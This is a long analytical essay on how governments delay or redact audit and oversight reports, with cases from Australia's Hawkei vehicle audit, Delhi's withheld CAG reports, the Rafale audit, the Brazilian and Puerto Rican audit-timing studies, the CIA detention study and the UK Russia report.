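When Defence left the programme, it lost access to current information about the rival vehicle. In August 2015 it told the government that the Hawkei would cost about 23 per cent more than the JLTV but would be more capable. It based this comparison on public information about the JLTV from 2011. Defence had invited only Thales to tender, so there were no competing bids, and comparison with the JLTV was the main way to judge value for money.

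### Two ways to remove a passage

Section 37 of the Auditor-General Act 1997 provides two ways to keep information out of a public report. First, the Auditor-General omits information if he considers that disclosing it would be against the public interest. According to *Audit Practice*, ANAO's current guidance for agencies, an audited agency can ask him to do this, but he makes the decision. This is close to the Lima Declaration, under which the audit office itself weighs the harm of disclosure. Second, the Attorney-General, a government minister, can certify that in his opinion disclosure would be against the public interest, and the Auditor-General must then leave the information out.

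The same six grounds apply to both. The first is harm to Australia's security, defence or international relations. Three others protect Cabinet deliberations, relations with the Australian states, and information the federal and state governments have shared in confidence. Another covers disclosures that would "unfairly prejudice the commercial interests of any body or person". The last covers any other reason the government could give a court for refusing disclosure.

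A certificate also restricts who can read the omitted information. The Auditor-General may include it in a confidential report, which he must give to the prime minister, the finance minister and any other minister responsible for the subject. He may not disclose it to either house of Parliament, a committee or an individual member. Ministers can therefore read findings about their own government's purchases that the opposition cannot, even in a closed hearing.

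In return, the public report must state that information is missing and on which grounds, but if there is no public report, there is no such notice.

When an Australian parliamentary committee published its *Review of the Auditor-General Act 1997* in 2001, no Attorney-General had issued a certificate. Parliament amended section 37 only once before the Hawkei audit, in 2009, according to the legislative history on the Federal Register of Legislation (2018).

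### From the draft to the certificate

Defence and Thales were already responding to the auditors' findings in late 2017, and by 3 January 2018 Defence had written a summary response for the report. The auditors had also worked with Defence to identify sensitive material through consultation drafts, regular meetings and formal advice. Thales received extracts from the proposed report.

In May, Thales asked the Federal Court for an injunction, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *ANAO releases scathing report into Hawkei*. The Guardian later reported on the company's court documents, in an article that a forum user copied into the thread *1.3bn Thales deal could have costed half with US*. The documents show that Thales wanted to remove six paragraphs comparing the cost of the two vehicles because they would affect the Hawkei's "marketability". According to Thales, those paragraphs found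 that Australia could have bought a similar vehicle through the American programme for half the price.

Section 37 required only that the Attorney-General form an opinion, whereas in court Thales would have had to persuade a judge. Porter signed the certificate on 28 June 2018 at Thales's request, according to The Canberra Times' *More government agencies seek to suppress audit reports*. Hehir received it the next day. On 5 July he wrote about it to Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, whose *Additional Documents* page lists his letter.

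The purchase went ahead while Porter considered the request, and the auditors kept updating their report. They spent an estimated A$223,000 on outside lawyers, about a quarter of the audit's total cost of A$870,000. On 6 September Hehir sent the confidential version to four ministers, and the public version came out that month.

This was eight months after Defence had drafted its response. The audit came too late to influence the choice of vehicle in any case, because Defence had signed the contract in 2015. But by the end of June 2018 Defence had accepted only 20 of the 1,100 vehicles, and full-rate production had not begun. Parliament could still have used a finding about value for money to question ministers about the rest of the order.

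### What was missing

The public report marks each cut with a grey square and the words "Omitted—certificate". One square falls in the middle of the overall conclusion. The sentence before it says Defence tested the vehicle extensively and arrived at a design that meets most of the requirements. The sentence after it is positive about the project's governance, but notes that Defence had accepted extra risk by starting production before it had fixed reliability problems. Without the missing text, the conclusion reads as mildly favourable.

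Hehir refused to present what was left as his conclusion. "I have not been able to prepare a report that expresses a clear conclusion," he wrote. He issued a formal disclaimer, which auditors often do when they cannot get enough evidence. Hehir had enough evidence and had already reached a conclusion, but the certificate prevented him from publishing it in full. Under ANAO's auditing standards, his only other options were to withdraw from the audit or narrow it. He chose to publish with a disclaimer to give Parliament as much information as he lawfully could.

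The cuts also made the remaining text more favourable to the purchase. The report still includes Defence's estimate that the Hawkei would cost 23 per cent more, with a warning that it relied on old data. If Thales described the missing paragraphs correctly in its court documents, the auditors' comparison put the Hawkei at about twice the price of the alternative. Elsewhere, Defence argues that intellectual property rights and other non-financial benefits added to the vehicle's value, but a grey square directly before this argument hides the criticism it was answering.

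Much of the other criticism survived. The report still says that Defence:

- spent A$221.3 million on other Thales vehicles to keep the company's factory open while it waited for a decision on the Hawkei, and left this out when it assessed the Hawkei's overall cost;
- did not tell the government about a study it had commissioned, which found that building the Hawkei in Australia would carry a substantial premium and bring limited regional benefits;
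- did not explain the full implications to its minister when the United States chose a manufacturer for the JLTV one week after the Australian government had approved the Hawkei.

Defence's records also indicate that Thales refused to negotiate over anything significant once it knew about the approval. A footnote gives the JLTV's reliability as nearly three times the American requirement, while Defence's 2018 review described the Hawkei's results as "well below the requirement".

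A careful reader could guess from all this that the missing conclusion was unfavourable. But ministers can dismiss a guess far more easily than a formal finding by the Auditor-General, and Defence never had to answer the missing conclusion in public.

The auditors did not contest every cut. Hehir had already decided to leave out some of the information that the certificate covered. He also made changes in response to comments from Thales, such as adding a footnote and clarifying a table. ANAO printed the company's reply with numbered notes marking these changes. Readers can therefore check how the company's comments affected the text, but they cannot check the passages removed under the certificate.

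### The arguments about security and sales

Thales welcomed the removal of information "that could have endangered soldiers' lives or unfairly prejudiced commercial interests". The risk to soldiers is a serious concern, because an audit of an armoured vehicle can contain details of which blasts the vehicle survives and where its protection is weakest. A comparison with another vehicle could reveal the same details.

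But Hehir told the parliamentary inquiry that he had already worked through the report with Defence to make sure nothing in it could jeopardise national security. Defence knew the vehicle and had good reason to protect its soldiers. Michael West Media's *Federal ICAC now* reports that Hehir remained "unaware as to why" the certificate relied on that ground. The cuts in the report's summary also fall where the auditors discuss price and value, while the general account of the blast and ballistic tests remains.

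For each of these cuts, the certificate said only that security, commercial harm or both applied, so the public cannot tell whether a given sentence might have endangered a soldier or only cost Thales a sale. If Porter had said which grounds applied to each passage, readers could at least have seen how much of the audit he had removed for commercial reasons alone.

The commercial argument has some merit, and it resembles AI developers' claims about trade secrets. Companies negotiating with a government may share fewer prices and other confidential details if they expect auditors to publish them. Thales also had foreign sales to protect. Defence believed the Hawkei could suit Australia's security partners, and the JLTV was an obvious competitor. An official Australian finding that the JLTV cost half as much could have lost Thales orders and put some of its more than 400 Australian jobs at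 risk.

An official comparison with a cheaper rival could hurt sales, and this seems to have been a bigger problem than revealing the confidential price. The public report still gives the value of the acquisition contract, A$1,328.5 million, and the number of vehicles, so anyone can work out that the price was about A$1.2 million per vehicle, trailers included.

The Act protects companies only from unfair harm. A buyer who chooses a cheaper vehicle after reading an accurate comparison has not treated Thales unfairly. The harm would be unfair if the comparison were misleading, for example because the two vehicles had different capabilities or because the Americans were buying many more vehicles. Thales complained that the auditors gave no value to Australian industry and jobs. ANAO replied that its assessment had taken the government's industry aims into account, and that it used the JLTV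 for comparison because the government had kept it as the alternative. Thales could have made its case in its printed response and let readers judge.

Parliament's need to know was particularly strong because Thales had no competitor in the tender. Some of the information may have been too dangerous to publish, but a small group of members could have heard it in private. Section 37 ruled this out, even for information that was only commercially sensitive.

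### The release under freedom-of-information law

The ANAO is exempt from Australia's freedom-of-information law, so nobody could use it to obtain the missing passages from the auditors. But Hehir had to send a copy of the confidential report to the prime minister, whose department is not exempt.

When the department first released this version of ANAO's *Army's Protected Mobility Vehicle — Light* (2018), it withheld some pages, including the whole page that contained the conclusion. It cited exemptions for defence, internal deliberations, the government's financial interests and business affairs. Judging by the paragraph numbers, the withheld pages also contained several paragraphs that were already in the public report, so the officials had held back more than the certificate required.

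Rex Patrick, an independent senator, challenged the department at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. About three years after the audit came out, he won the release of the full report. The Canberra Times reported that the suppressed finding was that the billions of dollars spent on the vehicles were not value for money. This fits the account in Thales's court documents, and it means the certificate had removed the answer to the question the auditors set out to investigate.

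The tribunal was the first body outside the government to examine the case for secrecy and rule on it, and the government lost. Section 37 provides no similar appeal against the Attorney-General's opinion. The decision does not prove Porter was wrong in June 2018, because the tribunal was applying a different law, and prices and technical details become less sensitive over three years.

### Parliament's inquiry and the law since 2018

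Each new Auditor-General needs the approval of the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which also examines the audit office's budget. The committee opened an inquiry into the certificate and held hearings in October and November 2018. Porter wrote to the committee the day before the second hearing. The law forbade Hehir to tell members what the certificate had removed, so they had to assess Porter's decision without that information from him.

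The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Issuing of a Certificate under section 37 of the Auditor-General Act 1997* (April 2019) listed points for the next review of the Act to consider. Such reviews happened only about once a decade, and the last had been in 2010. Hehir therefore urged Parliament to hold the next one during the term that began in 2019, according to The Canberra Times' *Auditor-General urges review after Porter's intervention on armoured vehicles*.

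Patrick, who sat on the committee, and its deputy chair, the Labor MP Julian Hill, also called for a review. Hill said no Australian government had ever before gagged the Auditor-General to stop him giving his conclusions on a contract's value for money. He added that the government had "never adequately explained itself" (*Politicians call for review of auditor laws*, The Canberra Times).

The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit did hold the review, and its *Terms of Reference* specifically included the operation of section 37. The committee's report, *Review of the Auditor-General Act 1997* (2022), discussed the section's effects in a chapter on the audit office's independence. In January 2026, nearly four years after the report, the committee's *Government Response* page listed replies only from the audit office, the latest from October 2023, and none from the ministers who could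 propose a change in the law. The government may have replied elsewhere.

The certificate power remains in force. ANAO's 2026 guidance describes the same two ways of removing information and the same ban on disclosing it to Parliament. From August 2026, the Auditor-General lets agencies brief their ministers on a finished report before it reaches Parliament, which gives ministers more warning of the findings. Ministers already receive an advance copy two business days beforehand. They can use this time to prepare a response, but the text is already final.

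There appears to be no public record of a second certificate. Australian Defence Magazine warned in 2018 that the Hawkei case set a precedent, and in 2021 The Canberra Times reported that more government agencies were trying to suppress audit findings. This does not show that the Hawkei case encouraged them. The Auditor-General can refuse such requests, but the agency or contractor can still ask the Attorney-General for a certificate.

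## Governments that choose when a report is released: India, and the measured effect of timing

An Indian government decides when to present an audit report to the legislature, so it can keep the whole report from the public without editing it or giving a reason. In Australia, by contrast, the Attorney-General had to sign a certificate to cut passages from an audit, and the published report showed where the cuts were. In Delhi, ministers held audit reports for up to 16 months, and the city voted before the legislature had seen them. Studies of local audits in Brazil and Puerto Rico give some idea of how much such timing matters.

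### A duty without a deadline

The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) audits India's national government and its states. Under Article 151 of the constitution, the CAG submits reports on the national accounts to the President, who "shall cause them to be laid before each House of Parliament". Reports on a state go to its governor, who must have them laid before the state legislature. The article sets no deadline, and neither did its 1948 draft. *Audit reports*, a page in an online archive of the constitution, gives the text of both versions.

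In practice, the signed report goes first to the government it audits. Under regulations issued in 2007, the CAG's office sends the signed copies to the finance secretary, who must take "prompt action" to pass the report to the President or governor and have it presented to the legislature. The President's or governor's office receives an unsigned copy at the same time, so it knows the report exists. In Canada, by contrast, the Auditor General sends reports straight to the Speaker.

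Delhi is a union territory with its own elected assembly. A 1991 law repeats the duty in Article 151 for Delhi, but with a Lieutenant Governor chosen by the national government in place of a state governor. Like Article 151, it sets no time limit. During the events described here, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) led the national government and was the opposition in Delhi, where the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) governed. Both parties therefore had a political interest in when the reports came out.

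### Delhi's 14 documents

By December 2024 the Delhi government had 14 CAG documents that it had not presented to the Assembly: ten audit reports and four annual accounts. The Delhi High Court's judgment in *Vijender Gupta v. Government of National Capital Territory of Delhi* (2025) lists how long the finance minister or chief minister kept each file before sending it to the Lieutenant Governor.

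| Document | Reached the finance minister | Days held |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of Delhi's finances, 2021–22 | 2 Aug 2023 | 497 |
| Four audits, including vehicle pollution and child protection, and two sets of accounts | 9 Aug 2023 | 490 |
| Two sets of accounts, 2022–23 | 21 Feb 2024 | 294 |
| Audit of liquor regulation and supply | 8 Mar 2024 | 278 |
| Audit of Delhi's finances, 2022–23 | 11 Jul 2024 | 153 |
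| Audit of public health services | 24 Sep 2024 | 78 |
| Audits of the Delhi Transport Corporation and of several other departments | 10 Dec 2024 | 2 |

These figures probably understate the delay, because they count only the time after the finance department passed each file to the minister. Three of the audits that arrived in August 2023 have report numbers from 2022. The Lieutenant Governor's office put the delay at more than a year and a half, according to Business Standard.

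The government sent the reports on only after the opposition went to court. In autumn 2024 Vijender Gupta, the BJP's leader in the Assembly, and six colleagues asked the High Court to make it do so. On 2 December, while the Assembly was sitting, the government's lawyer told the court that this need not be the last session, since the Assembly's term ran until mid-February. Two days later the Speaker adjourned the Assembly without setting a date for its return, and it did not meet again before the election.

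Atishi, the finance minister and by then also chief minister, sent the files to the Lieutenant Governor on 11 and 12 December, and he approved them on the 13th. On 16 December the government's lawyer promised that the Speaker would have the reports within two or three days, and the court closed the case. On the 19th the Speaker told the BJP members that he had received nothing. They filed a second petition, and the government sent the reports to the Assembly on 24 December, the day the court took up the new case.

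Justice Sachin Datta gave judgment a month later. He held that presenting the CAG's reports is mandatory even though the law sets no time limit, and he found "inordinate delay" and a "disdainful disregard" for the government's constitutional duty. But he refused to order a special sitting, because only the Speaker can recall an adjourned Assembly and the courts may not direct how he uses that power. With the election days away, the judge told the government to present the reports as quickly as possible once the new Assembly met. The opposition therefore did not get the reports before the vote. British voters were in a similar position in December 2019, when a parliamentary committee's report on Russia was finished but had not been published.

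### The government's defence

The government told the court that the petitions were politically motivated, according to Scroll's *Delhi government dragged its feet on tabling CAG reports before Assembly*. The petitioners were its electoral opponents and wanted the findings out before the election, but their motives do not affect whether the government had a duty to present the reports.

The government's better argument, which the Speaker's lawyers also made, was that a special sitting would achieve nothing because the Public Accounts Committee could not examine the reports before the Assembly's term ended. The Assembly refers the CAG's reports to this committee, which can question officials and may reject the auditor's findings. The Speaker's lawyers added that the main purpose of tabling a report is to let legislators examine it, rather than to make it public. These arguments have some merit,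 because an audit finding can be wrong and a report released days before a vote gives the accused party little time to answer it.

But the government had created the shortage of time. When the Assembly last met, on 4 December, ministers already had 12 of the 14 documents, and they had held seven of them for more than a year. The committee could have examined those well before the election. The judgment records several arguments that tabling had become pointless, but no explanation of why ministers had kept the documents for so long.

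### The reports come out under a new government

After the AAP lost the election, the BJP government tabled the liquor audit on 25 February 2025, in the new Assembly's first session. The file had reached the previous finance minister 354 days earlier.

The auditors estimated that the AAP's liquor policy had cost Delhi about 20 billion rupees in revenue. Scroll's *Delhi government lost Rs 2,000 crore due to AAP liquor policy* breaks down the loss. Delayed permissions for shops accounted for 9.4 billion, and Deccan Chronicle's *CM Rekha Gupta tables CAG report on excise policy in assembly session* links these delays to municipal wards where the shops did not conform to the rules. Delhi lost another 8.9 billion by not inviting new bids for surrendered licences, 1.4 billion through irregular Covid-related waivers, and the rest through mistakes over security deposits. The auditors also found that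 the excise minister, Manish Sisodia, had ignored recommendations from an expert panel.

The Week's *AAP suppressing CAG findings on excise policy to cover corruption Delhi BJP* (2025) reported that BJP members accused the AAP of suppressing the audit to hide corruption, and that one of them said it had not presented any CAG report since 2017. The court's list casts doubt on that last claim, because the oldest annual audit on it covers the year to March 2020. If the government had stopped presenting reports in 2017, earlier audits should be on the list too.

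The new government also used its control over release dates. Gupta, who had led the court case, was now the Speaker (The Pioneer's *BJP to present 14 CAG reports on AAP government in Delhi Assembly*). Yet the government did not table the audit of the Delhi Transport Corporation, which reported inefficiency and financial losses, until 24 March. The AAP's ministers had held that file for two days. Atishi, now in opposition, pointed out that the Assembly had held every report since December and asked why the government had not tabled them all (Punjab Kesari's *Atishi questions delay in tabling 14 CAG reports, urges Speaker to act* (2025)). Spacing out the reports gave members time to debate each one and gave the BJP repeated opportunities to attack its predecessor.

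### The prices missing from the Rafale audit

In 2019, India's national government influenced a report's contents as well as its timing. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) of India's *Capital Acquisition in Indian Air Force* (2019) examined 11 purchases, including a politically contentious order for 36 Rafale fighter aircraft from France. On 15 January the defence ministry asked the auditors to remove the commercial details of the Rafale deal, citing confidentiality terms in two agreements with France. On 5 February the CAG's office expressed its "reluctance/refusal", saying that the cuts would make the report hard to understand and that it had never removed prices from an audit before. The ministry insisted the next day, on security grounds, and the auditors complied. When they explained why, the auditors mentioned no law that required them to comply.

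The published list of contracts gives the price of every purchase except the Rafales, for which it shows the code "BXX". The report still included the auditors' conclusion about price. PRS Legislative Research's *CAG Report Summary* explains that they found the 2015 deal 2.86 per cent cheaper than the terms of an earlier competition, which had never led to a contract. This is roughly the reverse of the Australian vehicle audit, which was published with many of its figures but without its conclusion. Indian readers could not check the percentage, but they knew who had asked for the cuts because the CAG set out the exchange of letters in the preface.

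Frontline reported that Parliament received the Rafale report in February, shortly before a general election, and had no opportunity to discuss it. The auditors had held their closing meeting with the ministry only on 31 January. The government therefore took only weeks to release a report whose finding about price helped it, whereas Delhi's ministers held critical reports for over a year. This contrast is weak evidence of a pattern, because the governments were different and the Rafale report also harshly criticized the air force's purchasing system. To find out how much timing matters, researchers need many audits whose dates the audited party did not choose.

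### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government created such a set of audits by accident. In 2003 it began to pick municipalities by public lottery and audit how they had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each one, and the federal comptroller's office then posted a summary of the findings online and sent it to the media. Municipal elections followed in October 2004. The lottery decided which municipalities were audited before the vote and which after, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects.

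In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan compared 205 municipalities audited before the election with 168 audited after it. All 373 had mayors who were eligible for a second term. From each report, they counted the violations that pointed to corruption: rigged purchasing, diverted funds and inflated invoices.

On average, an audit before the election lowered a mayor's probability of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. But the effect varied widely with what the auditors had found. About 53 per cent of eligible mayors won again where a pre-election audit found no corruption, compared with only about 20 per cent where it found three violations. In municipalities audited after the election, re-election rates stayed close to 40 per cent almost regardless of what the auditors later found, since voters did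 not yet know.

In the researchers' preferred estimate, a pre-election audit that found two violations cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and one that found three cut it by almost 14. Opponents used the reports. In Viçosa, a small town in the state of Alagoas, the challenger displayed the auditors' findings on a large screen in the town centre, and the mayor lost by 200 votes.

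Local radio, the main source of political news in small Brazilian towns, made the effect stronger. When auditors found three violations, a pre-election audit reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points in towns with one local station and by about 4 in towns with none. Radio also spread news of clean audits, and in towns with a station where auditors found no corruption, the mayor's chance rose by 17 points.

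These estimates are imprecise. When Ferraz and Finan fitted a straight line to all 373 municipalities, each extra violation lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.8 percentage points, but they could not rule out a true effect of zero. Their preferred estimate excludes the 11 municipalities with more than five violations, and even then it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. A curve fitted to the full sample did show a significant fall of nearly 18 points at three violations. Radio stations were not assigned to towns by lottery, so towns with a station may differ from the others in ways that affect the result, although it held when the researchers allowed for differences in literacy, income and population density.

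Another limit, which matters more for cases like Delhi's, is that the study measures the combined effect of being audited and having the findings published. In the municipalities audited late, the auditors had not yet done the work, so there was no finished report to hold back. Publication probably accounts for most of the effect, since the effect depended on how bad the findings were and on whether radio could spread them. The mayors also had no say over the date. Ferraz and Finan looked for signs that well-connected mayors had obtained more favorable reports and found none.

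### Puerto Rico's regular audits

Puerto Rico's mayors knew that auditors would come, whereas Brazil's could not have prepared for the first audit lotteries, which covered money they had already spent. Puerto Rico's government has routinely audited its municipalities and published the results since the 1950s, according to *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?* (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009), an early version of the research that drew on reports from 1987 to 2006. A municipality's report could come out before or after an election, depending on its place in the audit cycle.

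In *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) compared municipalities in these two positions and found that corruption was roughly two thirds lower where the audit was due before the election. But later audits of the same municipalities found no less corruption than elsewhere, even though their mayors had been re-elected more often.

The researchers argue that timely audits help voters pick politicians who respond to being watched but remain corruptible. An earlier version of the paper, *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2012), suggested instead that voters were choosing more competent mayors. The data show who won and what later auditors found, which is consistent with both explanations.

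The design is also weaker than Brazil's because a regular cycle, though harder to manipulate than a date somebody picks each time, is not random. If the places audited early differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure, those differences might explain some of the gap in corruption.

Pre-election audits seem to have helped mayors in Puerto Rico and hurt many in Brazil, but the results are compatible. A Puerto Rican mayor who expected a report before the vote could behave better and then campaign on a cleaner record. Many Brazilian mayors had already broken the rules when the lottery picked them for an audit, but Brazilian mayors with clean reports also did well.

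The studies differ more on what happens after an audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, a follow-up study of the Brazilian programme by Avis, Ferraz and Finan, found about 8 per cent less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. Brazil's mayors could not know how likely another audit was, so the first one may have made them more cautious. In Puerto Rico, a mayor who had just been audited could expect some time before the next audit.

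### The value of choosing the date

The same audit findings can have different consequences depending on when they are released. Three violations greatly reduced a Brazilian mayor's chance of re-election if voters learned of them before the election, but barely reduced it otherwise. An audited government therefore has a reason to want control over the release date. This does not show that any particular government has used such control to limit electoral damage, and neither study observed a government that had it.

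The incentive also depends on the findings. A government with a clean report has some reason to release it quickly, although the evidence that clean reports win votes is weaker than the evidence that bad ones lose them. In Brazil, the gain in votes was detectable only in towns with a radio station, and even there it was statistically borderline.

The effect may not be the same size in a place like Delhi. Ferraz and Finan argue that voters punished mayors whose record was worse than they had expected, and that many already assumed some corruption. Delhi has far more news media than a small Brazilian town, and the BJP had long accused the AAP of corruption over its liquor policy. The audit might have changed few votes if the government had presented it on time, and the AAP lost the election even though it had not been presented.

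Mayors in Puerto Rico appear to have stolen less when they expected the auditors' report to reach voters before the next election. If they had been able to postpone the report themselves, they would have had less reason to hold back, and any additional theft would not show up in election results.

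## Reports on intelligence agencies: the CIA detention study and the UK's Russia report

Legislators who oversee intelligence agencies work from secret files, so before publishing a report they need clearance from a government that takes the agencies' advice. In the United States, a Senate committee spent much of 2014 arguing with the administration over which words to black out of a study of CIA detention. In Britain, the agencies had approved the text of a report on Russia by October 2019, but the Prime Minister did not clear it in time for publication before the December election.

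### The Senate's study of CIA detention

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. It used coercive methods on some of them, including waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to investigate, and approved the resulting study by 9 votes to 6 in December 2012. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, recounted the inquiry in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014).

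Feinstein's staff reviewed 6.3 million pages of CIA records. They interviewed nobody, because the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation and the CIA would not tell its employees to give interviews. Instead they used records of interviews by the CIA's inspector general and its oral history programme. The committee's senior Republican withdrew his party from the work, so the Democratic majority's staff wrote the study alone.

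The CIA took six months to comment. Feinstein had promised to correct any error the agency found, and the committee changed one bullet point, which did not affect the findings. If the CIA disputed a conclusion, the committee could keep it and explain the disagreement in the text. This was close to the standard the Lima Declaration sets for national auditors. The serious problems began only when the committee sought permission to publish.

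On 3 April 2014 the committee voted to seek declassification of a 480-page executive summary and 20 findings, according to *Intelligence Committee Votes to Declassify Portions of CIA Study* (Office of Sen. Dianne Feinstein, 2014). The committee did not submit the full study, which has more than 6,700 pages and about 38,000 footnotes.

The administration returned the summary on 1 August with about 15 per cent blacked out. James Clapper, who oversaw the CIA and the other intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, wrote in *DNI Clapper Statement on the Minimal Redactions to Senate RDI Report* (2014) that his office had led a review by several agencies. Feinstein nevertheless spoke of "the CIA's redactions", and Jay Rockefeller, her predecessor as chair, complained of the White House's "strong deference to the CIA". The CIA helped to decide what the public could read about its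 own conduct.

### How a few missing words can break an argument

Clapper called the redactions minimal and pointed out that half of them were in footnotes. But the committee had put much of its evidence in the footnotes, and which words the reviewers removed matters more than how many. Martin Heinrich, a Democratic member, compared the result to a novel with 15 per cent of its words blacked out, in a statement quoted in emptywheel's *The Most Transparent Admin Evah Boasts of Declassifying 6.2% of Torture Report* (2014).

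The study's first group of findings concerned whether the coercive methods worked. The CIA had justified the methods by claiming they produced life-saving intelligence that was "otherwise unavailable". The committee's staff took 20 cases that the CIA had presented as successes and traced the intelligence in each. Feinstein said none supported this claim. In some, information from another source had led to the arrest or stopped the plot. In others, the detainee's information had played no part, or the plot had never been a real threat.

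To prove that intelligence came from another source, the committee had to describe that source. Reason (2014) reported that US officials told the Washington Post the administration had removed such material, including references to intercepted communications. Suppose a report states: "Officers learned the courier's name from an intercepted call in March and interrogated the detainee in July." If a reviewer blacks out only "an intercepted call in March", readers can no longer tell that officers had the name before the interrogation, which was the reason for including the sentence.

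Reviewers have a legitimate reason to protect intercepts, since targets who learn that an agency can hear a certain kind of call may stop making them. But the Republican senator John McCain suspected that officials who opposed releasing the CIA study mainly wanted to hide how little useful intelligence the interrogation methods had produced. The same redaction could serve either purpose, and outsiders could not judge whether an intercept from a decade earlier was still sensitive.

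The reviewers also removed pseudonyms that the committee had used for CIA officers so that readers could follow one person through the report without learning who it was. The Nation's *Senators to Obama* reported that the committee had created these names, while Reason reported that the CIA had supplied them.

Two pseudonyms left in the report, SWIGERT and DUNBAR, show why such names matter. They stand for two contractors who drew up the list of coercive techniques, used them on detainees, judged whether detainees were psychologically fit for more, and evaluated the programme as a whole. In 2005 the two men formed a company to expand this work, and the CIA paid them and the company more than $80 million. If black bars replaced both names, readers would still learn that contractors had done each of these things, but not that the same two people had done all of them, and so would miss the conflict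 of interest that the committee found.

A US official quoted in Ballotpedia's *CIA interrogation tactics investigation* argued for removing the officers' pseudonyms on safety grounds, saying "A pseudonym itself is little protection from exposure". Someone who knows where and when an officer served may be able to match a pseudonym to a real person. Terrorists or a foreign intelligence service could then target that officer. The risk is hard to remove because pseudonyms are useful to readers for the same reason they are risky, since they connect one person's actions.

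The emptywheel blog argued that the CIA wanted to break those connections to hide evidence of crimes. The redactions alone cannot establish that motive. A reviewer worried only about safety could sometimes have kept the pseudonym and cut the dates and postings that might identify the officer. But dates and postings may also be evidence in a report about what particular officers did at particular prisons.

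### Four months of bargaining

Feinstein refused to publish the August version. Bennett (2014) reported in *Senator Feinstein* that she said the redactions "eliminate or obscure key facts" supporting the findings. The United States has bodies that hear some appeals over declassification, but the committee and the administration settled this dispute by negotiation.

In October, The Intercept (2014) reported concerns that the CIA was stalling until Republicans could take control of the Senate. A CIA spokesman called the story completely wrong and said the agency expected the report to come out. Republicans won the Senate in November and were due to take over the committee in January, so Feinstein had only weeks left to reach a settlement as chair.

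On 8 December the White House counsel, Neil Eggleston, wrote to her that more than 93 per cent of the text was now declassified and that officials had worked through over 400 of the committee's requests. The negotiations had cut the redacted share from 15 per cent to less than 7, restoring more than half of the blacked-out text. Eggleston's percentages also covered the dissenting members' views, so the figures for the summary alone may differ slightly.

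Both sides said the restored text did not endanger national security. If so, either the reviewers had cut much more in August than security required, or the two sides had found safer wording for the same facts. In both cases, a first set of redactions is a poor guide to how much an agency needs to keep secret. The committee discovered this only because its members and staff could read the full text and challenge each cut.

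The committee published the summary on 9 December 2014, eight months after submitting it, but some of the argument was still missing. Feinstein told the Senate that the CIA had deployed officers with histories of "violence and abusive treatment of others", but that redactions limited what she could say about them. Rockefeller said that the CIA, with the administration's strong support, had insisted on removing pseudonyms, and that their removal hid important connections.

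Rockefeller also said the White House had asked the committee to conceal some of the redactions, so that readers would not know anything was missing. When readers can see a redaction, such as a black bar or the grey squares in the Australian vehicle audit, they know that an argument that looks weak may have had more support. If the redaction were hidden, they would probably blame the committee for the gap in the argument.

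Feinstein decided "not to seek declassification of the full Committee Study at this time", VICE News reported. An undated page by Document Afterlives, a project at the City University of New York, lists the study as still classified. The committee never submitted the full study for release, which kept far more of its work hidden than the reviewers' redactions to the summary did.

### The Russia report and the Prime Minister's approval

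The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. It oversees the domestic security service MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, the eavesdropping agency GCHQ and other intelligence bodies. The ISC's *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014) explains that members agree to remove a passage only if the agency clearly demonstrates the damage that publishing it would cause. They also want readers to see where text is missing. For the CIA detention study, by contrast, the US Senate Intelligence Committee received a blacked-out text and had to argue for each passage it wanted back.

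The committee must send its report to the Prime Minister before giving it to Parliament. Section 3 of the Justice and Security Act 2013, *Reports of the ISC*, lets the Prime Minister have material removed only if, after consulting the committee, the Prime Minister considers that it would harm the continued work of the intelligence agencies or of others doing related government work. The committee must then leave the material out and tell Parliament that something is missing.

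The Act does not let a Prime Minister hold back a report because its timing is awkward, but it sets no deadline for a reply. A Prime Minister can therefore block a report by not answering, without having to identify a harmful passage. The Intelligence and Security Committee says on its website that, by convention, it asks for an answer within ten working days.

The committee finished its report on Russia in March 2019. Its chair, Dominic Grieve, told the House of Commons that the agencies and the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, then worked through corrections and redactions. By early October they were satisfied that publishing the agreed text would not damage the agencies' operations (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee Report on Russia*, 2019).

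The committee sent the report to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, on 17 October. Parliament stopped sitting on 5 November, ahead of the election on 12 December. The committee can present a report only while Parliament is sitting, and its members lose their posts when Parliament is dissolved, so if approval came after 5 November, the report could not be published before the election.

Downing Street said such reports had to pass through several "administrative stages and processes", according to Euronews (2019). In the Commons, the Foreign Office minister Christopher Pincher argued that the Act obliged Johnson to check the report carefully and that no rule set a deadline. He added that recent reports had taken about six weeks and that Johnson had been busy negotiating Britain's withdrawal from the European Union.

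The number of days alone supported the government's position. Johnson had held the report for 19 days when Parliament stopped sitting, and in the two examples Pincher gave from 2018, Downing Street had taken 27 and 20 days to reply.

But the six weeks that Pincher cited ran until publication, including the proofreading and printing that follow approval. The committee usually allows about three weeks for those steps and can shorten them. In 2019 staff were ready to publish within an hour of Johnson's approval, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Russia report could have been published within an hour* (2019). Even at the usual pace, one of Pincher's examples took less than five weeks in all.

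Grieve's main objection was that Johnson had given no reason for not following the convention, which the committee's staff told him had never happened before. The agencies had said publicly that morning that publication would not harm their work. Conservative members of the committee supported Grieve in the debate, so the complaint did not come only from the opposition.

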